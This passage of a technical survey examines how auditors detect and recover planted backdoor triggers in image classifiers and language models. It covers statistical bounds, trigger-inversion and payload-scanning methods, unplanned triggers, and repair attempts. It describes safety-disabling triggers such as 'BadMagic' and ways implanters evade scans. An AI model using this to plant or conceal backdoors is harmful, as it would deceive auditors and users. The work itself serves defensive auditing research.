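A small example separates what the auditor needs for elicitation from what exact recovery requires. Suppose an auditor knows that a model has one of three implants:

| Implant | Intended trigger | Working set |
|---|---|---|
| A | $a$ | $\{a,x\}$ |
| B | $b$ | $\{b,x\}$ |
| C | $c$ | $\{c\}$ |

The auditor tries $c$ and the model behaves normally, which rules out C. Since $x$ works in both A and B, the auditor now knows that $x$ is a working trigger without having tried it. But the intended trigger could still be $a$ or $b$.

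In general, let $S$ be the set of implants that the auditor has not ruled out, $F(h)$ the working set of implant $h$, and $z^*(h)$ its intended trigger. The auditor can be sure of elicitation when at least one trigger works in every remaining implant:

$$\bigcap_{h\in S}F(h)\neq\varnothing$$

The auditor can be sure of exact recovery when all the remaining implants have the same intended trigger:

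$$z^*(h)=z^*(h')\quad\text{for all }h,h'\in S$$

For elicitation, Hwang and Seok prove that an auditor who must never be wrong can stop testing as soon as one trigger works for every implant the model might still have. Knowing which implant it has is sufficient but usually unnecessary, just as a doctor needn't distinguish two infections that respond to the same drug.

The common trigger has to work in all the remaining implants. If their working sets were $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$, every pair of implants would share a trigger, but no trigger would work in all three, so none would be certain to work.

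An auditor can recover the trigger exactly even when several possible implants fit the evidence, since those implants may differ only in their payload or training data. However, using the recovered trigger may not elicit the behavior, because the model may have learned a different condition from the one intended.

In the original example, the auditor could distinguish A from B by trying $a$. Another implant, D, could have $x$ as its intended trigger but also respond to $a$ by accident. Its working set would be $\{a,x\}$, the same as A's. If A and D give the same answers to every prompt, no amount of prompting will show whether the implanter chose $a$ or $x$. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the training file.

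Evidence often makes an implant less likely without ruling it out. For example, if the auditor assigns a probability of 45% to A, 45% to B, and 10% to C, then $x$ has a 90% chance of working as a trigger, but the best guess at the intended trigger has only a 45% chance of being right.

### A bound for two similar triggers

Even when a trigger is identifiable in principle, the auditor typically has only one model, not the whole distribution of models the trigger could have produced. A result named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam limits how well any auditor can do.

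Suppose an implanter flips a fair coin to choose between triggers $a$ and $b$, trains a model and hands it over. The total variation distance between the two distributions of models is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set $E$ of models:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_a,P_b)=\max_E\,|P_a(E)-P_b(E)|$$

Whatever method the auditor uses, there is some set $E$ of models for which they answer $a$, and they answer $b$ for all others. The probability that they are right is

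$$\tfrac12P_a(E)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-P_b(E)\bigr)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl(P_a(E)-P_b(E)\bigr)\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P_a,P_b)$$

The probability of error is therefore at least $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, the form that *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) gives. If the total variation distance is 0.1, the error is at least 0.45, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An auditor who always picks the trigger under which the observed model is more probable reaches this limit. As *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes, every test has some chance of error unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

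The bound applies to anyone who has only the model, however powerful their computers. Running more prompts doesn't lower it, because the answers depend on weights that the auditor already has. A second model, trained independently with the same trigger, would add evidence. The distance for $n$ such models is at most $n$ times the distance for one, so with five models the error could fall no lower than 0.25.

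Pichler and colleagues apply the same inequality to detection. They consider a detector that has the training file and knows the distributions of both clean and poisoned examples. Suppose the file is expected to contain 25 poisoned examples and the two distributions differ by 0.01. The distance between a clean file and a poisoned one is then at most 0.25, so even this detector errs at least 37.5% of the time. But an example with "Quartz ledger:" and a wrong answer is so unlike a clean one that the bound doesn't rule out any level of accuracy in detecting such examples.

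If the auditor needs the trigger only up to an equivalence class, the bound applies only to triggers in different classes. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) makes this adjustment for statistical estimation by choosing two possibilities that remain far apart after allowing for equivalence. For elicitation, the bound may not apply at all. If $x$ elicits the behavior in every model that either trigger would produce, answering $x$ is always correct, even if the distributions are identical.

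### Counting bits

Le Cam's bound compares two triggers, but the auditor of the capital-city model has about $5.8\times10^{18}$ four-token phrases to consider. If the implanter chose one uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the auditor's initial uncertainty is

$$\log_2(49{,}152^4)=4\log_2(49{,}152)\approx62.3\text{ bits}$$

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The mutual information between the trigger and the evidence measures how many bits of uncertainty about the trigger the evidence removes on average. Suppose the uncertainty starts at 62.3 bits and the evidence removes 30, leaving 32.3.

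Fano's inequality turns the remaining uncertainty into a probability of error, $p_e$. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain the reasoning in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. Imagine that someone who knows the trigger first tells the auditor whether their guess is right, which takes at most one bit. If the guess is wrong, naming the trigger takes at most another 62.3 bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be more than the average cost of this procedure:

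$$32.3\le1+62.3\,p_e$$

so

$$p_e\ge1-\frac{30+1}{62.3}\approx0.50$$

An auditor with 30 bits of evidence will therefore name the wrong phrase at least about half the time.

The error can be much greater than that. An auditor could come close to the bound if the evidence revealed the whole trigger in 48% of cases and nothing in the rest, which also averages 30 bits. But if the evidence is 30 yes-or-no answers, there are only $2^{30}$ possible sequences of answers, so the auditor can name at most $2^{30}$ different phrases. By the counting argument in Hwang and Seok's theorems about queries, the chance of being right is then at most about one in 5.4 billion. Scarlett and Cevher also warn that Fano's inequality can be weaker than other methods when the sample is limited.

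Elicitation is easier because one answer can be right for many intended triggers. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for this case, and *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) also develops one. This version divides the number of possible triggers by $N$, the largest number of them for which a single answer would be acceptable. Suppose that any given phrase would work in the models produced by at most $2^{20}$ (about a million) of the possible intended triggers. The effective uncertainty then falls from 62.3 bits to 42.3, and the lower bound on the error falls from 0.50 to about 0.27.

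These figures assume that every four-token phrase is equally likely. If the auditor knew that the implanter had joined two words from a list of 5,000 and added a colon, there would be only 25 million possibilities, or 24.6 bits of uncertainty. Under Fano's inequality, 30 bits of evidence could then be enough to identify the trigger.

### Three obstacles to exact recovery

When an auditor can't name the intended trigger, the evidence may not contain the information needed to identify it. This is true of implants A and D if the auditor can only prompt the model. It is also true of "Quartz ledger:" and "QUARTZ LEDGER:" after conversion to lower case, even if the auditor has the weights. In these cases, neither a faster computer nor more evidence of the same kind will help. The auditor needs something from an earlier stage, such as the file before conversion or the implanter's notes.

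In other cases the evidence carries information about the trigger, but the auditor needs a prior to interpret it. *Bayesian inference for inverse problems* illustrates this with three different signals whose blurred versions are practically indistinguishable. The investigator can't tell from the blurred data alone which signal is the original, and so has to add information from elsewhere.

The choice of prior can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose the evidence is $2^{30}$ times, or about a billion times, more probable if the trigger is "Quartz ledger:" than if it is any other phrase. If all $5.8\times10^{18}$ phrases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "Quartz ledger:" is the trigger is only about one in 5.4 billion, because there are so many alternatives. If the auditor has good reason to believe that the implanter used the list of 5,000 words, and both words are on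 it, the same evidence gives a probability of about 98%. But if the true trigger can't be made from words on the list, no evidence can lead the auditor to the right answer while they keep that prior.

Theoretical work on detection also shows that assumptions are necessary. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. They then assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which gives them a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the set of possible training examples is infinite and poisoned examples can overlap with clean ones, then for every general-purpose detector there is an attack it can detect no better than by guessing. They add that detection can still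 succeed in specific settings, and conclude that any method that works must use some assumption about the adversary, stated or not.

The remaining possibility is that the evidence determines the trigger but recovering it takes too much computation. An auditor who knew the base model, the clean data, the payload, the seed and the training recipe could train a model on each four-token phrase and compare its weights with the suspect model's. If each run took a minute, one machine would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Some cryptographic backdoors rely on this difference between what the evidence determines and what an auditor can feasibly compute. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered models from honest ones, which leaves open whether an auditor with unlimited time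 could do so.

How hard a trigger is to recover depends on the method as well as the problem. Khilar found an exact token of the intended trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two kinds of model, using a statistic calculated from the weights, without retraining or prompts. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty meant to defeat this scan. The trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking, but in all eight models it still ranked first at some individual place in the weights. An auditor whose scan fails therefore can't conclude that the weights contain no trace of the trigger.

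## The cost of finding any trigger that works

Finding any trigger that works is easier than recovering the exact one that was planted, but it can still take millions of queries. The number of queries depends mostly on how many candidate triggers work and on how much auditors can learn from a failed attempt about where to look next.

### Working backward from a known payload

Trigger inversion means starting from a payload and searching for an input that produces it. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a classifier give every picture the same wrong label normally takes large changes to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if someone has trained the classifier to respond to one. Their method looks for the smallest such patch:

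$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\bigl(t,\,f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\bigr)+\lambda\lvert m\rvert$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images, $t$ is the suspected label, and $\Delta$ is a pattern of colors. The mask $m$ sets how much the pattern replaces the image at each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The function $\ell$ measures how far the classifier $f$ is from predicting $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large masks. Colors and mask values vary continuously, so the auditor can use gradients to improve them in small steps. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the classifier assigns the label $t$ to more than 99% of the patched images.

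A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so an auditor who doesn't know the payload can run the search once for each label and check whether any of them needs an unusually small patch. For a model that recognizes 1,283 faces, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole list took 5.2 hours. Abandoning unpromising labels early cut the total to 1.3 hours.

The recovered patches worked slightly better than the planted ones, with success rates above 97.5% in every model. Some looked much like the original trigger. But in a model whose planted trigger was a large square, the recovered patch was in a different place and less than a tenth of the size. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter call a recovered trigger "successful" if it has a high attack success rate and "faithful" if it is close to the planted one.

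### Searching over words

Gradients are harder to use on text, because there is no token halfway between "ledger" and "register". *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways around this. One method lets each position in the trigger hold a blend of tokens during the search, then settles on a single token afterwards. Another, called GCG, keeps real tokens throughout and uses gradients only to suggest replacements.

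To try GCG on the capital-city model, an auditor would put four arbitrary tokens in front of the question about Peru and aim for the answer "Quito". The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would raise the probability of that answer. The auditor runs the model on the most promising replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats the process. In practice they would use many questions at once, since a prefix that works on only one question has little use.

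These methods need the model's weights and a known payload, and they have struggled in contests to reconstruct planted triggers. One difficulty is that ordinary words can outrank the trigger. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously.", which makes it label negative reviews as positive. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how far each one pushed negative reviews toward "positive". Words like "Effective" and "adept", which sound positive anyway, filled the top of the list, while "seriously" ranked 830th.

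A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token phrases, so a search usually builds a phrase one token at a time from a short list of good starting tokens. Extending every token on a list long enough to include the 830th would take too much computation. Li and colleagues penalized tokens that change the model's internal features in the same direction as a real positive review would, and "seriously" rose from 830th to second place.

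A method that is good at confirming a suspected trigger can still be poor at discovering one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studies backdoors that use a pair of opening and closing tokens to hide text from a language model. When the true pair was on a list of 192 candidates, the scoring method picked it out easily. But a search that started from random tokens and kept each improvement never found it, because the score hardly changes until a candidate shares part of the trigger.

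### Searching without gradients

An auditor without access to the weights can still score a candidate trigger by trying it on a set of inputs and counting how often the payload appears. They can then change the candidate slightly and see whether the score improves. Hwang and Seok tested this kind of search on image classifiers. The candidates were arrangements of white pixels in an 8-by-8 square, and the search added or removed one pixel at a time. Scoring each candidate took 96 predictions, so a limit of 32,768 predictions covered about 340 candidates.

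Using only whether each prediction was the target label, the search found a trigger with a success rate of at least 90% in 87% of trials on ordinary backdoors. It succeeded in only 8% of trials on a type called GRASP, whose training data includes correctly labeled images with a noisy version of the trigger. It never succeeded on a variant of another type, BELT. That variant's training data includes correctly labeled images with one of the trigger's nine pixels missing. Like the decoys in the capital-city model's training file, these examples train the model to ignore near misses. The planted trigger still works, but a search that relies on partial success gets little guidance.

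Output probabilities give an auditor more information. Bhasin and colleagues compare the suspect model with a clean one and keep the tokens whose probabilities differ most. They then have the suspect model continue from each of these tokens, and they look for long runs of text that it produces with near certainty.

### When the payload is unknown

A language model's payload can be any text, so an auditor can't go through a list of labels. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3.4\times10^{31}$ possible seven-token payloads. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) first tried searching for the trigger and the payload together. The researchers planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a model and ran four search methods on it. All four ended with an error score of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload would have scored 0.1.

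One solution is to search for the payload alone. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so training on a planted example teaches it to produce the payload after the trigger and also to continue the payload from its earlier tokens. If an auditor supplies the payload's first token as the start of the answer, the model may complete the rest without the trigger. The auditor can try every token in the vocabulary this way, on about 20 ordinary prompts, and look for one that leads to the same continuation each time.

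One model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After the word "We", the average probability of "have" on 20 prompts was only 17%, below the 26% for "are", so a scan that always took the most likely word would have chosen "are". When several words have similar probabilities, the method therefore also checks the probabilities of the word that follows each one. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 99%, while no word after "We are" was above 17%.

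Shen and colleagues also derive an approximate lower bound. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model produces the payload's $t$-th token when it already has the earlier ones, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. Then for every token after the first,

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the share of training examples that are poisoned, $m$ is the length of the payload in tokens, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The model's average probability for the whole answer is $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and $\beta$ on clean ones. Because the vocabulary is large, the last term in the denominator is usually tiny, and the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For a ten-token payload with $\alpha=0.8$, even the last token should have a probability of at least about 0.78.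 The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload never occur in clean data and that the model learns every token of an answer equally well. Real payloads can begin with common words such as "We", so actual probabilities sometimes fall below the bound.

Across 153 models, the scan's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger searches. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A scan took about 13 minutes on average, but about 40 for models with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The scan needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, and it recovered a planted file-deletion command word for word from a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service.

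Writing the first word of the model's answer gives the auditor the payload but not a trigger, because an ordinary user usually can't write that word. Knowing the payload gives the trigger search a target, but the search is still hard because one phrase has to produce every token of the payload on many different prompts.

The method also requires the payload to be a fixed text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method doesn't apply to backdoors that switch off a model's safety training, because the harmful answer then depends on the question. The capital-city model's payload also varies, because the model agrees with whatever the user suggested.

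Even a specific security flaw is hard to recover as a payload in computer code, because it can be written in many ways. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave the scan the correct first token for 84 poisoned models, and it recovered the payload in only 42.9% of them. Their scanner compares the structure of the generated code instead of its exact wording, and it was right about more than 97% of 117 models. But the auditor must specify in advance which kinds of flaw to look for.

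An implanter can also try to defeat the scan by scattering pieces of the payload through clean answers, so that one piece no longer predicts the next. Shen and colleagues found that this worked once the implanter had altered 40% of the training examples. At that level, the quality of the model's ordinary answers dropped by a third, and the payload appeared without the trigger on about one prompt in ten.

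### What guessing at random costs

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, review a multi-year US intelligence research program on backdoors. They say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the program's contests, but that it takes a lot of computation. They consider traditional detection methods infeasible for large language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs.

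Hwang and Seok count the queries an auditor needs to find a trigger that works. One query is one prediction by the model, and computation between queries is not counted. The model is a classifier with a known target label, and the auditor has a public set of candidate triggers, which are changes to the input, such as adding a particular patch. As before, the auditor succeeds by returning any candidate $z$ whose attack success rate $g_f(z)$ is at least $\tau$. This rate is measured only on inputs whose correct label is not the target.

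The simplest strategy is to draw $L$ candidates at random, test each on $r$ fresh inputs, and return any whose measured success rate reaches $\tau$. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of candidates work, and that every candidate's true success rate is at least $\eta$ away from the threshold. Then

$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\le(1-\rho)^L+2Le^{-2r\eta^2}$$

The term $(1-\rho)^L$ is the probability that none of the candidates drawn works. The rest covers the chance that testing puts some candidate on the wrong side of the threshold. To keep the total below $\delta$, it is enough to allow half of $\delta$ for each, which gives

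$$L=\left\lceil\frac1\rho\ln\frac2\delta\right\rceil,\qquad r=\left\lceil\frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4L}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, the margin $\eta$ is 0.1, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then $L=1{,}000\times\ln40$, which rounds up to 3,689 candidates, and $r=50\times\ln(295{,}120)$, which rounds up to 630 inputs per candidate. The total is about 2.3 million queries. If only one candidate in a million works, the total is about 3.6 billion.

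These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. If most failing candidates almost never produce the payload, the auditor can drop each of them after a few inputs and save most of the queries. Without a margin, the formula gives no finite number, because a candidate whose true rate is almost exactly $\tau$ could need any amount of testing.

Because the cost depends on $\rho$, elicitation becomes cheaper if a model also responds to thousands of phrases that nobody chose.

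### Two families that differ in their wrong answers

An auditor who learns from failed attempts can do much better than random guessing, but Hwang and Seok show that the improvement can't be worked out from success rates. They show this by constructing two families of possible models, called FAST and SLOW.

In the version with 24 possible models, the auditor has one of them and must return a working trigger for it. Each model has exactly one working trigger, no two models share one, and these 24 triggers are the only candidates. The auditor has a complete table of how each model would respond to each candidate, but doesn't know which model they have. Every success rate is 0 or 1 and is the same in FAST as in SLOW.

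The families differ only in the label a model returns when a candidate fails. The sixteen models that matter most can be numbered from 0 to 15. In FAST, certain candidates make a model return label 1 or label 2 depending on one binary digit of its number. One candidate shows whether the number is odd or even, another the next digit, and so on. Each answer halves the possibilities, so the auditor needs four queries to narrow sixteen models to one.

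In SLOW, each of the same candidates makes one model from the lower half, numbers 0 to 7, return label 1 and the other seven return label 2. In the upper half, one model returns label 2 and seven return label 1, so each label still comes from eight of the 16 models. If the auditor keeps getting label 2, the first answer leaves seven models from the lower half and one from the upper half, and the second leaves six, all from the lower half. After that, each query may remove only one more model, so the auditor can need seven queries in all. The other eight models in each family return different labels, so the first answer sets them apart and they take fewer queries to resolve.

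If an auditor is equally likely to have any of the 24 models, a single query returns each label with the same probability in FAST as in SLOW, so it provides the same number of bits about which model they have. The two families differ only over several queries, because each answer in FAST is about a different digit, while the answers in SLOW largely repeat one another.

With $H \ge 12$ possible models, an auditor needs $\log_2(2H/3)$ queries to guarantee success in FAST and $H/3-1$ in SLOW. For about 1.57 million possible models, that is 20 queries in FAST and 524,287 in SLOW. Even to succeed half the time in SLOW, the auditor would need at least 262,143 queries.

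FAST needs fewer queries only because the auditor sees which wrong label each query produces. If the auditor learns only whether a query produced the target label, each "no" rules out a single model, and both families need $H-1$ queries.

Hwang and Seok also trained real image classifiers to behave in this way, one for each possible model in each family. The candidates were small black-and-white patches in the corner of a photograph. They checked all 6,048 combinations of model and patch on one fixed photograph, and every label matched the design. On 9,000 other photographs, each model's own trigger worked at least 99.97% of the time and no other candidate reached the 90% threshold. The exact query numbers from the theorem therefore apply to these classifiers:

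| Possible models | FAST, with labels | SLOW, with labels | Either family, yes or no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

In these families, finding a working trigger also identifies the model. In Hwang and Seok's other version, neighboring models share working triggers, so the auditor can stop before identifying the model. With 48 possible models, elicitation then takes 4 queries in FAST, 8 in SLOW and 23 with yes-or-no answers. Each number is lower than before, but the gap between the families remains, so the need to identify the model does not explain it.

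### How much of this carries over to real audits

The theorem assumes that the auditor has the target label, a finite list of candidates that is certain to include a working trigger, and a table of every possible model's responses. An auditor of an image classifier can do without the target label by repeating the search for each possible label. But nobody has a table of how every possible backdoored model would respond to every patch, and without it a wrong label is hard to interpret.

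The models are also artificial, since Hwang and Seok chose the models' wrong answers to make the two families differ. One such example proves that success rates and label frequencies don't determine how much work a search takes, but it doesn't show how often real backdoors resemble FAST or SLOW.

Hwang and Seok's pixel-by-pixel search gives some indication, because they ran it with and without the wrong labels. At the largest budget, the labels raised the success rate on ordinary backdoors from 87% to 89%, lowered it on GRASP from 8.3% to 7.5%, and left it at zero on the BELT variant. The best possible search can't do worse with the labels, since it could ignore them, but a particular search may gain nothing if it has no good way to use them. The comparison is only descriptive, because they had used the same models to develop the search.

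Khilar's capital-city model returns "Lima" after almost every wrong prefix, so an auditor who sees only the answers gets close to yes-or-no feedback. The feedback is this limited even though a language model, unlike a classifier, can return any text after a failed attempt.

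## Why inputs nobody planted also work

"Marble register:" may work in the capital-city model because training on "Quartz ledger:" taught the model to agree after similar phrases, or because such phrases could easily sway the model before anyone tampered with it. To find out which, an auditor would have to try the phrase on a model trained the same way but without the altered examples.

### Triggers in ordinary models

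An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker usually computes the change from gradients, separately for each input. A change that makes a classifier label one photograph of a cat as a dog may not work on another photograph.

A natural backdoor is closer to a planted one, because the same change works on most inputs. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models from the internet, all trained normally on clean data, and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. Existing scanners, which look for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

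One of these models classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made it assign the same wrong label to 93.82% of 50,000 test images. For comparison, a patch that attackers had planted in another ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

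Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the makeup of the training data. If most training reviews that mentioned the Rotten Tomatoes website were negative, for instance, a model could learn to treat "tomatoes" as a sign of a bad film. The word would then work as a trigger even though nobody planted it, and an auditor who kept looking for a planted phrase would be looking for one that doesn't exist.

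### How planting one trigger could enable others

Planting can also produce triggers that the implanter didn't choose. Lelle's adapters, for example, learned to respond to "RFC" or "per" instead of the full citation. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* offers a general explanation for image classifiers, which work in two stages. The first stage turns the picture into a list of features. In the networks the researchers used, a small color picture of 3,072 numbers becomes 512 features. The second stage, $g$, uses the features to choose a class. If $t$ is the class the attacker wants, the backdoor region is

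$$R_t=\{z : g(z)=t\}$$

which is every list of features $z$ that the second stage assigns to class $t$. The argument that many inputs lead there has five steps:

1. The planted trigger shifts a picture's features. Averaging the shift over many pictures gives a direction, $d$.
2. For most individual pictures, the shift points roughly along $d$.
3. Moving along $d$ raises the score of class $t$ a lot and barely changes the other scores.
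4. Any change to a picture that moves its features far enough along $d$ will therefore produce class $t$, even if it looks nothing like the planted trigger.
5. The first stage compresses its input, so many different changes to a picture can produce the same shift.

This argument depends on assumptions and isn't stated as a theorem, though the researchers describe it as a theoretical proof that alternative triggers are inevitable. They assume that both the planted trigger and the model's normal answers survive most small disturbances to the picture, such as image compression. They also assume that step 2 holds about as often as the planted trigger works, and that the part of the shift that doesn't lie along $d$ has little effect on the score of class $t$.

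The assumption about small disturbances guarantees some alternative triggers, since the planted patch plus a little noise is technically a different trigger. It doesn't guarantee one that looks different from the patch. That depends on step 5, which is equally true of clean classifiers because they also compress their inputs and have a region of features for every class.

An experiment on 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, supports the first three steps. The researchers moved the pictures' features along $d$ without changing the pictures. The average probability of class $t$ rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the planted trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

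To find actual pictures that produce this shift, they used gradients to adjust the pixels of each picture $x$ so as to maximize

$$J(x)=-\ell\bigl(t,f(x)\bigr)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the classifier $f$ is from predicting $t$, $\varphi(x)$ is the picture's features, and the angle brackets measure how far those features lie along $d$. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. In the main tests, no pixel value could change by more than 32/255, about an eighth of its range.

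The tests covered three image collections, with 10, 100 and 200 classes, and two network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They used four kinds of planted trigger: a small white square, a faint overlay of a Hello Kitty picture, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern that a second network generates for each picture. For the square, overlay and warping, the alternative triggers worked on 89–100% of pictures in every combination of collection and network. For the generated patterns, they worked on 63–98%. Sometimes the alternatives worked on far more pictures than the planted trigger did. In the ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, the planted warping worked on 60% of pictures and the alternatives on 100%.

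### Alternatives that survive a repair

The researchers then tried to repair backdoored ResNet-18 models with two published methods. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its internal units in ways chosen to cause errors. NAD retrains a model to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one. With ten classes, a trigger with no effect would succeed about 10% of the time.

| Planted trigger | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
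|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Overlay | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Warping | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Generated pattern | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

A simpler repair assumes the defender has already recovered the planted trigger. The defender adds it to pictures, labels them correctly and retrains the model on them. This also reduced the planted trigger's success rate to near chance, except for the generated patterns, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

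Retraining on the alternative triggers worked even less well. In the ten-class models with a planted square, overlay or warping, the triggers used for retraining still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

These results suggest that a defender can disable the planted trigger without removing the backdoor. This assumes that the alternative triggers use the backdoor, which the experiments don't establish.

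### The missing test on clean models

The researchers tested the planted triggers on clean classifiers, where they worked no better than chance, but didn't run the alternative-trigger attack on those classifiers. Ordinary adversarial examples could therefore still explain why the alternative triggers work, because an attacker who has the weights of an undefended classifier can usually make it output any class they choose with pixel changes of this size.

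Some of the paper's own results fit this explanation well. The researchers ran a standard adversarial attack, which aims for class $t$ and ignores the direction $d$. With the same limit on pixel changes, it did as well as their method or slightly better in all 12 comparisons on ResNet-18. They acknowledge that the standard attack may reach class $t$ by a route unrelated to the backdoor. When they let an attack end in any wrong class, it reached class $t$ less often than most other classes, which would be surprising if planting the backdoor had made that class easy to reach.

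The second term in $J$ is meant to keep the search on the backdoor's route. But by step 3, moving along $d$ mostly means raising the score of class $t$, which an ordinary adversarial example also does. The definition of $R_t$ doesn't help separate the backdoor from adversarial examples, since it includes everything the model assigns to class $t$, even genuine pictures of that class.

The same doubt applies to the repair results. BAN and NAD may have left part of the backdoor behind, or removed it and left a classifier about as easy to fool as any other. Running the same attack on clean models, before and after the same repairs, would help show which. If the alternatives succeeded much more often on the backdoored models, that would be good evidence that planting the backdoor made them work.

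The attack also computes a new change for every picture. The researchers leave finding one change that works across many pictures to future work, so this method doesn't yet give auditors a single working trigger to report, like the patch that Tao and colleagues found.

### Unplanned triggers in language models

In language models, the simplest unintended triggers are pieces of the planted phrase. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that make a model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. They tried ten fragments of each trigger on 50 such questions. In a version of Qwen 2.5, the planted word "BadMagic" worked on 50% of questions, "BadM" on 48% and "gic" on 6%. In a version of Llama 2, the figures were 70% for "BadMagic", 66% for "BadMag" and 32% for "gic".

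The comparison doesn't include the same questions without a trigger, which makes the Llama results hard to interpret. No trigger fragment scored below 30% on Llama, so the planting may have weakened the model's refusals in general. The Qwen result is more convincing because "gic" worked only 6% of the time. That model probably still refused most questions without a trigger, so "BadM" must have made a real difference.

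Li and colleagues also ran a gradient-guided search on five models. It returned garbled strings that were unrelated to the planted phrases but worked about as well on 712 harmful questions. On Llama 2, their success rate averaged 80%, compared with 82% for the planted triggers. The rates are close partly because the method kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate during the search. The search is also a variant of GCG, which attackers use to get harmful answers from models that have no backdoor. As with the image classifiers, running the same search on untampered models would show how many of these strings depend on the planting at all.

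Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, studied pretrained language models in which an attacker had planted six triggers, each tied to an artificial pattern in the model's output features. Their search recovered most of the planted triggers, and in several models it also found triggers that nobody had planted. These unplanned triggers produced features similar to those of planted triggers in combination, so they suggest that training on several triggers at once may be the cause.

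Zhao and colleagues count a word as a trigger only if adding it drastically changes a text's features and makes the features of different texts nearly identical. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between a text's features with and without the word must be below 0.4, and the similarity between the features of different texts containing the word must be above 0.9. They ran their search on a clean version of the language model BERT, and none of the 16 candidates it returned met either threshold. The first similarity was at least 0.88 for all of them, and the second was at most 0.74.

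The result comes from only one clean model, but it makes sense, because a clean model wouldn't be expected to produce an artificial pattern of features, whereas a clean image classifier already produces every one of its classes. The more unusual the payload, the less likely an input is to produce it unless someone planted it. Even if an input does produce an unusual payload, it may not be the input the implanter chose. Participants in a public contest to recover planted triggers also found triggers that the organizers hadn't planted.

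The number of other inputs that work may also depend on how much a planted behavior uses the model's ordinary machinery, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the attention heads involved when a trigger makes a model switch languages overlap with those that handle ordinary text in the new language, with 18–43% of the heads in either group belonging to both. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a Latin phrase that switches a model from English to French through an internal signal that stays separate from the model's usual representation of language. An input whose internal representation merely resembled that of French might not trigger this switch.

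### Triggers that barely restrict the behavior

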